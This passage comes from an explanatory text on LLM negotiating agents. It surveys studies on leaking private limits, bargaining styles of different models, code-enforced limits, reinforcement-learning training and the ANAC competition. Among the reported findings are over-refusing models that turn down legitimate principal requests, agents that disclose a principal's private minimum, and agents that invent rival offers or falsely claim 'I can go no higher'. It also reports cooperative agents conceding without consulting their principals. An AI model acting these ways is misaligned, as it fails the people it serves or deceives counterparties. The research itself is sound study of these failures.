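An agent can hurt its principal by revealing too much, as well as by believing too much of what it is told. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. Its principal asks for $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but wants the minimum kept private. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent answers that the seller would go as low as $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems motivated. This remark encourages the buyer to keep pushing for a lower price, even though it names no figure.

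Li, who works at Pine AI, a company whose agents negotiate bills by phone, and Shi tested 13 models on such tasks. The tasks also included legitimate requests, such as a principal asking for a summary of her own notes. Without these, an agent that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Nine models mostly refused the right things, three refused far too much, and one fell in between. These are the failure rates, averaged over prompts with and without instructions to be loyal:

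| Failure, % of runs (original tasks / new tasks) | Selective models | Over-refusing models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked private information | 12 / 18 | 3 / 1 |
| Leaked a private limit | 2 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Refused a legitimate request | 14 / 9 | 67 / 82 |

Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven rules about loyalty and also trained smaller models to behave as if they had that prompt. Neither method reduced both kinds of failure, and agents that leaked less also refused more of their principals' ordinary requests. A negotiating agent needs to avoid leaks without refusing too much, because a seller that won't answer questions about the car will lose buyers.

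Explicitly telling agents to keep something private does not reliably stop them from disclosing it. In one version of *MAGPIE* (2025), a privacy test for negotiating agents, the prompt lists the private facts and the penalties for disclosing them. Li and Shi note that agents still leaked a lot, although nobody was trying to trick them. *MAGPIE* counts hints as partial leaks, because an opponent may be able to work out the rest.

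Many leaks happen when an agent tries to justify a request. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that made reasonable requests but supported them with facts the other side hadn't asked for. An agent buying a repair might ask for fast delivery and explain that the factory will stop on Monday without the machine. The request didn't need that explanation, and the seller can now charge more. When the researchers reran one such scenario with a different random seed, the same model made its request without leaking anything, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent will keep a secret.

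Sensitive information can't always be withheld from an agent, because the agent often needs it to negotiate. For example, an agent can't respect a limit it hasn't been given. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore proposes that software outside the agent check each outgoing message for limits, stock levels or signs of deadline pressure. The software could allow more disclosure to a long-term partner than to a new supplier.

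Even an agent that writes nothing can give away its limit through its offers. Suppose a buyer's agent concedes at a steady pace over ten rounds, starting from 60, and next offers 64 and 68. A seller that has guessed the method can extend the line to round ten and find the limit of 100. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding random variation to the offers so that they satisfy a condition called differential privacy. For any two budgets A and B that the method must make hard to tell apart, and any set of offer sequences S, the condition has the form

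P(S | A) ≤ e^ε · P(S | B) + δ

With small ε and δ, the offers look almost the same under either budget. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, a seller that initially thought the two budgets equally likely could become at most 62% sure of either one. In the paper's tests, the method made an opponent's guesses 43% to 50% less accurate, and the agent still reached a deal in 90.4% of negotiations. Classical agents could also use the method, since their offers leak information in the same way.

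### Why words can move a language model

A classical selling agent doesn't change its price when a buyer writes that it is desperate, because the sentence isn't an input to its calculation. An LLM agent's input includes the text, so any sentence can affect its next offer, even one that gives a rational negotiator no reason to change it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that removing the text changes which side does better.

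This openness also lets agents argue without a formal language. An LLM agent can infer that if a machine is free from Thursday, no overtime is needed on Saturday, even though nobody wrote a rule connecting the two. But it won't necessarily check whether the sender would have written the same sentence even if it were false. Models can reason about this, but the GPT-5.1 buyer that accepted a false cost claim evidently didn't.

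Training probably adds to the effect. Models learn from human writing, in which friendly conversations often end in agreement and pleas are often followed by concessions. This may be why warmth worked between agents that had no relationship to protect. Li and Shi also think agents give in under pressure because of the training in agreeableness discussed earlier. However, their tests compared finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of that training.

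Requiring structured offers makes it clear what the parties agreed, but the model still reads the messages before it chooses its offer. If ordinary software enforces the buyer's limit of 130, no message from the seller can get the price above that, though a persuasive one might still move it from 100 to 125.

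## Choosing the model that negotiates

A designer can make a classical agent close deals earlier by changing one number in its concession curve. A language model, however, has bargaining tendencies that nobody specified, and these differed among the five models in the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues. A principal who picks a model for its price or general ability therefore also picks a bargaining style, usually without knowing what it is.

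### A market with strong and weak agents

Anthropic ran Project Deal, the office marketplace mentioned earlier, in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. The 69 participants worked in its San Francisco office and had $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded on the company's Slack. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents followed no fixed protocol and could not consult the people they represented.

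Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met and exchanged the goods.

Participants completed about two more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

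The price estimates are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because participants were assigned models at random but the deals that took place were not random. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of their price advantage came from searching rather than haggling. In the real market, participants averaged between five and six deals, so a difference of about $2.50 per deal would add up to roughly $14 per participant.

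Some participants had asked for a tough negotiator, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found a difference of only about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers with aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more, which was not significant either. The p-value for the buyers' difference was 0.78, which implies a standard error of about $2, so the data are also consistent with a saving of $3, more than the advantage of an Opus buyer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tough instructions are useless. In the later book-trading experiment, too, Anthropic found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

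Project Deal is unusual because people traded real belongings, but it was only a small pilot. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, most of the goods were cheap, and one company developed both models. By contrast, a firm negotiating a supply contract may face an opponent it will never meet, using another company's model.

### Finding a good contract

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. Only the buyer knows whether demand, D, will average 80 units or 40. The expected profits are:

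buyer: 60·E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30q

The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment only divides it. One more unit costs 30 to make and brings in 60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best quantity is therefore the average demand, which creates an expected surplus of about 2,161 when demand is high and 961 when it is low. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

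Liang and Xu compared the models with an equilibrium in which both sides bargain rationally and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. If the buyer goes first, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. Bargaining in this equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average.

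The study covered 9,840 negotiations, including many variations. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of these and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average.

| Tier | Models | Surplus captured (%) | Rounds | Loss-making deals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9 | 3.25 | 0.0 |
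| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4 | 2.93 | 0.6 |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0 | 2.75 | 19.2 |

Newer models have overtaken all nine, but the differences between tiers are still informative. The strongest models took the longest because they rejected mediocre early offers and kept looking. Sellers that went first opened with an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the best quantities for the two buyers. Buyers that went first revealed their demand through the quantity they proposed, but the two sides then haggled over the price.

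With the discount factors in the experiment, this delay reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34%. But a round between language models takes seconds, so a real firm might lose almost nothing by waiting a few more rounds.

Accepting loss-making deals is a more serious problem. One low-demand buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit margin, but it expected revenue of only about 2,161, so it would lose about 239. Two models that don't reason before they answer made nearly all such deals, GPT-4o-mini at a rate of 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the baseline model that can reason, was 2.9%. The two models that don't reason are also the oldest, so age may partly explain the difference.

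Once a model can reason, having it reason longer seems to matter less. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high shortened negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 but did not significantly change the total surplus or how the two sides divided it.

### Who gets the surplus

When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's share depended heavily on which company had developed it. These are the buyer's shares in percent:

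| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.9 | 41.9 | 39.8 | 40 |
| Google | 53.9 | 51.4 | 44.3 | 50 |
| Alibaba | 91.4 | 66.8 | 52.7 | 70 |

Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers, either because the model is tough as a buyer or because it is soft as a seller. Liang and Xu also paired the three flagship models with each other, which helps separate these explanations. The next table gives the buyer's percentage of the surplus for every combination.

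| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Both explanations are true. Qwen3-Max got the largest share of any buyer against every seller, and it gave away the most of any seller to every buyer. Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest buyer because it averaged 67% against the other two companies' models, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. But Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the seller that gave away the most, while Qwen3-Max's average covers only purchases from the two sellers that gave away less.

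The models' private reasoning gives some idea of how they differ. Gemini 3 Pro discussed how patient each side was and opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 thought more about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its costs and put up little resistance.

Nobody knows what causes these tendencies. Training on human feedback probably doesn't make models favour buyers in general, because all three companies use it and OpenAI's models favour sellers. The tendencies also depend on the prompts, so the same models might divide the surplus differently under other instructions.

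Restricting the agents to numbers lowered the agreement rate to 96.4% and the share of the possible surplus they captured to 92.8%, so talking helped them a little. The restriction also changed how some models divided the surplus. The buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini and from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini, fell from 51% to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash, and stayed at 91% for Qwen3-Max.

Liang and Xu report that the order of the three companies persisted in this condition, which is true of the flagships. Averaged over all three tiers, however, OpenAI's buyers got 52% and Google's 46%, the reverse of their order with text. Only Alibaba kept its position, at the top. A firm that moves its agents from free text to structured offers therefore shouldn't assume they will divide the surplus as before.

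### Ability and habit

In both Project Deal and Liang and Xu's study, the stronger of two models from the same company got better prices, whether it was buying or selling. Project Deal compared Opus with Haiku, and Liang and Xu compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. A GPT-5.2 seller kept 65% of the surplus against a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller kept 48% against a GPT-5.2 buyer. The stronger model sold for more mainly because it held out longer.

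General ability was a poorer guide when comparing models from different companies. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, it captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, slightly more than GPT-5.2, so it could clearly find a good contract. Yet it kept only 34% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 21% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro. The total surplus captured by both sides also fell to between 92% and 94% in these pairings.

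Liang and Xu conclude that a company's bargaining profile can override capability. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that equally strong models can bargain very differently, because the models they paired across companies were all flagships. The study doesn't show that a weak model that bargains hard beats a strong one from another company.

It makes sense for a principal to choose a model separately for each role. A firm that used Qwen3-Max for both purchasing and sales would have an excellent buyer and a poor seller. The other side's model matters too, but in these tests the three models ranked in the same order as buyers whichever model was selling. A buyer could therefore have chosen well without knowing which model it faced. Liang and Xu expect the shares and rankings to change when developers update their models, so a firm would have to repeat the comparison.

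### The patience in the prompt

In Rubinstein's model, the same discount factor represents how much a party loses by waiting and how patiently it bargains. Liang and Xu point out that these can differ when a language model does the bargaining. They call the principal's actual loss from delay economic patience, and the discount factor in the agent's prompt strategic patience.

Suppose each day without the repaired machine costs the buyer 3% of the deal's value. If ten rounds take a minute, delay costs the buyer almost nothing, and its economic patience per round is close to 1. If each offer needs a manager's approval, which takes a day, that patience is 0.97. In both cases, the buyer can write 0.9 or 0.7 in the prompt.

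Rubinstein's formula implies that a party should never appear impatient. The buyer that got 53% of the surplus when both discount factors were 0.9 would get 27% if its own factor were 0.7. The models' shares moved in the predicted direction, but by less. With a factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with 13% in the equilibrium. With the two factors swapped, they got 71%, compared with 91% in the equilibrium.

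To see which prompt serves a principal best, Liang and Xu put different discount factors in the prompt and calculated the results using the principal's real one. When the real factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated it truthfully. As buyers, five of them did better if the prompt made them less patient. With a prompted factor of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini gained 278 and GPT-5-mini 234, compared with an average available surplus of about 1,561. The gains came from more agreements, better terms or faster deals, depending on the model. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt exaggerated their patience with a factor of 0.9.

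These gains may not carry over to practice, because each agent in the experiment received both sides' discount factors. Changing the buyer's factor also changed the information the seller had about the buyer. A real principal can change only its own agent's prompt, and if that agent claims to be patient, the other side has no reason to believe it. Liang and Xu also picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which somewhat overstates the gains.

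They call patience the strongest influence on the division of the surplus, since it accounts for 90% of the variation that their analysis explains. But the analysis explains only 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share. It also leaves out the model's developer, so it can't show whether patience matters more than the choice of developer.

### When people cannot tell that their agent is weak

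After Project Deal, participants gave individual deals a fairness rating from 1 to 7, where each end of the scale meant that the deal was unfair to a different side. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. But if 1 and 7 meant unfair to the buyer and unfair to the seller, participants could have noticed unfair deals in both directions, and their ratings would have canceled out to an average close to 4.

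Such a disadvantage would be easy to miss. Some mistakes are obvious, as when one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. But a buyer who would have paid $20 for a lamp and gets it for $14 can't tell that a better agent would have paid $11.50. Anthropic could detect the disadvantage only because it had run the same market several times.

The satisfaction results can also suggest that the disadvantage didn't matter much. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Satisfaction with individual deals was only 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. People may care more about which items they get than about a few dollars.

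But with only 28 people, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that they had no preference. At least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be significant. If 61% of people really did prefer their Opus results, as in this sample, an experiment of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. The evidence for the price difference is much stronger than the evidence that people were equally happy.

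*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses how such gaps could affect society. Inequality can arise because some people have no agent, have a worse one or can run fewer of them. The paper argues that agents differ from earlier technology because they compete directly, so one person's better agent can make another person's results worse. It also describes how agents could reduce inequality, for instance by comparing prices and negotiating for people who could never afford an expert. Project Deal doesn't show which effect is larger, because it had no comparison group of people who bargained for themselves. Participants with Haiku did worse than those with Opus, but they may still have done better than they would have without an agent.

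Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, under which everyone would be entitled to an agent of adequate quality, even if others had better ones. This would do most to prevent mistakes that are costly against any opponent, such as accepting loss-making deals, which even the mid-tier models in Liang and Xu's study almost never did. It would do less to even out prices, because how the two sides divide the surplus depends on how their agents compare.

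*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, in which agents would carry credentials and deal only with others of similar capability. This wouldn't help a customer who has to negotiate with the only internet provider in town. Matching agents by capability could also miss differences in bargaining style. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max are both flagship models, yet Gemini took 79% of the surplus when it bought from Qwen3-Max.

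Developers could also train their models to aim for fair outcomes. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the result fair, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic declined to comment. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their own participants wanted less, so that everyone would get one. Colleagues swapping books may be happy with that, but a firm paying for an agent would probably want to be asked before the agent made such a concession.

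## Combining rules, prompts and training in one agent

After choosing a model, a builder can still change some of its bargaining behavior with instructions, move some decisions into ordinary code, and train the model further.

| Design | What chooses the price | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model alone | The model | A quick start and an answer to any proposal | The limit usually holds, but not always |
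| Prompted model with a check in code | The model, within the limit | No deal beyond the limit | Poor prices within the limit, and everything the model writes |
| Classical strategy with a model for the words | A formula or solver | Predictable concessions | Proposals the formula has no term for |
| Model trained on outcomes | The trained model | Better prices against opponents like those in training | Its behaviour against other opponents |

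### Prompts and checks

A prompt can improve how a model reasons about a negotiation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that telling a baseline agent to reason explicitly about its opponent substantially improved its results. But instructions don't guarantee that a model will stay within its limit. Bergemann and colleagues told every model to calculate its gain before acting, and GPT-4.1 sellers still sometimes broke their limits.

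A check in code removes this error. Before a command leaves the buyer's system, software compares the price with 130 for a fast repair or 100 for a slow one and blocks anything higher. The software can return the blocked command to the model with an error message, but it needs a fallback, such as refusing the offer, in case the model repeats the mistake.

Code can enforce the protocol too. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a layer of software between two agents to read every message before delivery. It returns messages that break a rule, such as an offer that refers to a deadline already past, and forwards suspicious ones with a note. Two small Llama models tested it by dividing 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse values. The best division creates a value of 400,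 while splitting both goods evenly creates 300, or 75% of the maximum. These are the average percentages in negotiations that ended in agreement, with 30 negotiations per setting:

| Model | Free conversation | Structured offers | Structured offers with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 | 83.5 | 82.8 |

The checks cut the standard deviation of the smaller model's results from 15.2 points to 8.3. The larger model's fell from 6.6 to 5.8, which could be chance. Average efficiency barely changed, because the rules allow an even split. The layer also had no access to private values. In a companion auction, Llama 3.1 8B at least once bid 100 for an item worth 90 to it, which is legal if the bid is well formed.

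Checks also depend on software parsing the messages correctly. In the free conversations, an early parser found agreement in 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's negotiations, and a corrected parser found it in 90% of those in a new run. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line.

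No check on prices affects what the agent claims. The rival offers that o4-mini invented in *LLM Rationalis?* would have passed one easily.

### Separating the strategy from the words

Having one program choose the moves and another express them is older than large language models. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) split an agent into three parts in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. A parser turned each message into a short code, so "How about 150?" became propose(150). A manager chose the next code. A generator then found a suitable sentence in a collection of 6,682 human conversations about Craigslist items and filled in the price.

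Networks that produced words directly were hard to control. After one was trained to get better prices, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price.

A more successful version combined a learned choice of move with hand-written rules for the price. The rules split the difference between the two current offers and rejected anything beyond the agent's limit. People who chatted with this agent rated it 3.6 out of 5 for human-likeness. The scores were 4.3 for other people and 3.0 for a network that had learned to imitate people word by word. The agent got better prices than people did but reached agreement less often, in 75% of conversations compared with 91%. Splitting the difference is easy to exploit. If the buyer has offered 60 for a fast repair and the seller asks 140, the rule gives a price of 100,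 but if the seller asks 200, it gives 130.

A large language model can write the sentences without a collection to draw on. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, had a formula set the buyer's offer p and a model write the message around it:

p = (0.5 + 0.5·t/T) × B

Here B is the budget, t the current turn and T the final one. This is the time-based tactic of Faratin and colleagues, with offers that start at half the budget and rise steadily. The agent accepts once the seller's price is no higher than its own next offer.

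The researchers tested it on 930 Amazon products against a GPT-3.5 seller. Without the formula, all 14 models in the main comparison lost money overall as buyers. Most made first offers close to their budget, and GPT-4's averaged 90% of it. Xia and colleagues report that the formula raised the deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%, and all seven models they tried it with made a profit. One was Phi-2, a small model built for basic coding and never trained for conversation. It completed 890 valid negotiations with the formula and 47 without it.

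The experiment is good evidence that a formula can keep a buyer from overpaying, but it exaggerates how much the buyer would earn. The buyers' share of the total profit exceeded 100% with every model, which means that the seller lost money overall. Costs averaged about 51% of the list price and the formula's first offer was 40%, so a seller that accepted early often sold at a loss. A seller with its own limit in code would have refused those offers.

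Newer systems give the language model more to do. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, used GPT-4o in a game about dividing camping supplies. The model judges whether the other side's last offer was fair and whether it has become more generous or greedier. It then chooses settings for a linear-programming solver, which searches for offers that maximise

own score + (1 − λ) × other side's score

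with a cap on the agent's own score. On average, the model set λ to about 0.9 against a partner that had become greedier, so the partner's score counted for only a tenth as much as its own. Against a more generous partner, λ was about 0.3. The model picks one of the solver's best offers by considering its tactics and how likely the partner is to accept. Fixed rules determine when to accept and when to leave, for example after three turns without a concession.

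This agent earned 24.3 points per deal against an ordinary GPT-4o partner, compared with 20.8 for a simpler version without the solver framework. But it walked away from 16% of negotiations, compared with 4% for the simpler version. Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, it averaged 21.2 points to the simpler version's 20.1, while its partner averaged 13.0 instead of 16.4. When the partner was instructed to be greedy, 85% of negotiations ended without a deal. The main results don't show how the simpler version did against that partner, so it is unclear whether holding out was worthwhile.

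*FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A planner picks the action, and if a price is needed, software draws it at random from a range that depends on the buyer's last offer and the seller's bottom price. The random draw should make it harder for a buyer to work out the bottom price from the pattern of offers. A language model then writes the reply. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) divides the work in the same way for a simulated opponent. The model is prompted to repeat the exact price and not to introduce new information.

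### One turn of a combined agent

Suppose the buyer's agent in the repair contract uses a formula to choose its offers and a language model to read and write messages. In round five of ten, the seller writes, "A fast job normally costs 125, but I could do it for 112."

1. *Parse the message.* The model has to extract an offer of fast delivery at 112 and recognise that 125 is only a comparison. *ACE* (2024), a system that coaches human negotiators, does this with a prompt that lists difficult cases. For example, "You said you would be willing to pay 12k?" counts as rephrasing an earlier offer. If the protocol requires tool calls for binding offers, software can read the terms from the command instead.

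2. *Update the opponent model.* By the Bayesian method described earlier, the new offer raises the chance that speed costs the seller an extra 10, and not 40, from 75% to 90%.

3. *Compute the offer.* The agent's target gain falls steadily from 60 at the start to zero in round ten, so it is now 30. Slow at 70 and fast at 100 both meet it. The fast deal leaves the seller 20 better off than the slow one if speed costs 10, and 10 worse off if it costs 40. The probability-weighted average is a gain of 17, so the agent chooses fast at 100. Accepting 112 would gain the buyer only 18, so the agent makes a counter-offer.

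4. *Test it against the limit.* Separate code confirms that 100 is below 130 and that the offer specifies both price and delivery. It also compares the offer with the previous one, fast at 94, to catch any sudden jump.

5. *Write the reply.* The model receives the terms and a list of facts it may mention, and writes, "We can confirm the fast repair today at 100." Software checks that the text contains no other price, then sends the binding offer as a separate command.

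This is essentially the BOA architecture with a language model at each end. It also helps keep the limit of 130 confidential, because the model that writes the reply never receives that figure and so cannot reveal it, whatever the seller asks.

The arrangement works less well when a message doesn't fit the formula, such as an offer to lend the buyer a spare machine. The builder can have the model estimate the loan's value or have the agent ask the principal.

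### Training by imitation and by reward

A builder with access to a model's weights can train it to bargain differently. Bergemann and colleagues did this in two stages with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to reproduce the moves of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with a copy of itself. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as the negotiating partner. Each model attempted every scenario eight times, and training made the moves in its better attempts more likely.

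The 8B buyer's share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation training, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation training, then rose to 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

Imitation made the 14B seller worse off overall. Sellers' shares after this stage ranged from 51% to 68%, depending on the price level. Even with a 68% share, closing 49.3% of its deals would earn this seller only 34% of the available surplus, down from 38% before training. The 8B buyer, which had started weakest, improved on both measures, and its deal rate rose from 53.5% to 69.8%.

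The reward in the second stage was

R = 0.5 × (parsing + execution + consistency) + utility

The first two terms reward well-formed commands. The consistency term penalises moves such as accepting a worse deal than one already rejected. Utility is the share of the surplus for a good deal, and zero for an impasse or a loss-making deal.

Suppose a repair costs the seller 110 and the buyer offers 100. The seller gets a utility of zero whether it refuses or accepts and loses 10, so the reward gives the model no reason to refuse. When a profitable deal is possible, the seller gets a positive utility for closing it and still gets zero for leaving, so the model learns to close deals in general. In negotiations with GPT-4.1 where no good deal existed, the 8B seller went below its limit 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's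 rate never exceeded 0.25%.

Bergemann and colleagues also attribute the lost surplus to this reward, but the reward can't be the whole explanation. After imitation, the 8B buyer earned about 28% of the available surplus, counting impasses as zero. After reinforcement learning, it earned 20.4% per deal, so at that rate it would have earned less than before even if it had closed every deal. The training reduced the quantity the utility term was supposed to increase. The terms for well-formed commands may have outweighed the utility term, or the training may not have worked well.

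### A reward that penalises bad deals

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that separates a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. For a deal at price P, with a buyer's budget B and a seller's cost C, the buyer receives

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. For a slow repair with a budget of 100 and a cost of 60, a price of 70 earns 0.75. An impasse earns zero. If the cost is 110, any price the seller can accept earns −1, so leaving is better. Offering more than the budget or breaking the message format also earns −1 and ends the negotiation.

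The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was an untrained copy of it. Software blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to exploit the mistake that had inflated profits in Xia and colleagues' experiment. Training took about 60 steps, each using 512 negotiations of up to six rounds.

The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases. It initially opened close to its budget but learned within 12 steps to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20, it opened so low that sellers often refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers and reached more agreements. After step 30 it lowered them again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

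The researchers then tested it on 128 products it had not seen in training, against both the original seller and GPT-5.4:

| Buyer | Reward, original seller | Deal rate (%) | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0 | 0.408 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4 | −0.274 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8 | 0.182 | 91.4 |
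| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2 | 0.106 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8 | 0.122 | 92.6 |

The trained buyer earned about twice as much as the best larger model against either seller. It also did best against sellers told to beg, insult or refuse to budge. The paper gives two different sets of figures for GPT-5.4 against the sellers told to insult or refuse to budge, but the trained buyer did better than both sets.

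Liu and colleagues attribute the final phase to persuasion, but they didn't test persuasion separately from the prices. In their own example, a low opening offer and a seller that quickly named a minimum price could explain most of the improvement more simply. The buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it offered $50, then revealed that $56 was its maximum and paid that. After training, it opened at $10, and the seller immediately said it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted.

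With its last offer, the trained buyer wrote, "I can go no higher", although it could have paid $26 more. The reward does not discourage such false claims, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that models trained for profit became more dishonest.

The comparison also lacks a buyer that sets its prices with a simple formula. All the untrained opponents in the table chose their own prices, the task at which Xia and colleagues found language models weakest. Liu and colleagues object that an external formula takes strategic decisions away from the model, but a principal who wants predictable offers may prefer that. Until someone tests the formula buyer and the trained buyer against the same seller, it is unclear how much of the trained buyer's advantage a formula could provide.

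### What training may overfit to

A trained agent learns what works against its training partner, which may not work against anyone else. He and colleagues trained one version of their manager against a simulated partner that often gave in after a few turns of insistence. The manager learned to repeat its offer without ever lowering its demands. People found this annoying, and only 22% of their conversations with it ended in agreement, although it got its full target price in the ones that did.

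The later experiments show milder signs of the same problem. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer reached a deal 92% of the time with the seller it had trained against but 75% of the time with GPT-5.4, while the untrained GPT-5.4 buyer reached one about 91% of the time with both. Part of the trained buyer's toughness therefore seems to suit a softer seller, though that buyer still earned more. When no good deal existed, Bergemann and colleagues' 8B seller broke its limit in 6.5% of negotiations against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. Their imitation stage carried over better, raising the 8B buyer's share of the surplus on the cheapest items from 1.8% to 31.5% against o3-mini.

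None of these training partners could take its business elsewhere or remember how the agent had treated it. A firm that orders 200 repairs a year from the same shop would need to include that relationship in the reward. Otherwise, the agent might negotiate a low price on the first repair but leave the shop resentful during later ones.

For a contract with a few known issues, the easiest combination to inspect and correct is a formula that sets the offers and a language model that writes the messages. Training makes more sense for a firm with many similar negotiations and a wide range of opponents to test against. Even then, code should enforce the agent's limit. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer offered more than its budget in 1.2% of negotiations with the seller that refused to make concessions. Comparing each offer with the budget before sending it would have prevented this.

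## Testing a negotiating agent

If a buyer's agent gets the fast repair for 90, it may have bargained well or met a seller that conceded easily. One negotiation can't show which, so researchers score agents over many negotiations with many opponents. Classical agents have had a public test of this kind since 2010.

### The competition and its platforms

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began with seven participants, and more than 850 had entered by 2025, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. Each negotiation takes place in a domain, which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) defines as a set of issues with their possible values and a private utility function for each agent. In a round-robin tournament, every agent negotiates with every other agent, and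 the organisers average the scores.

The organisers provide software that passes offers between the agents, keeps time and calculates the utilities. The early contests ran on GENIUS, a Java program. The current platform is NegMAS, a Python library that can also simulate a market where each agent negotiates with several others at once. ANAC publishes the code of the entries, so anyone can test a new agent against old ones.

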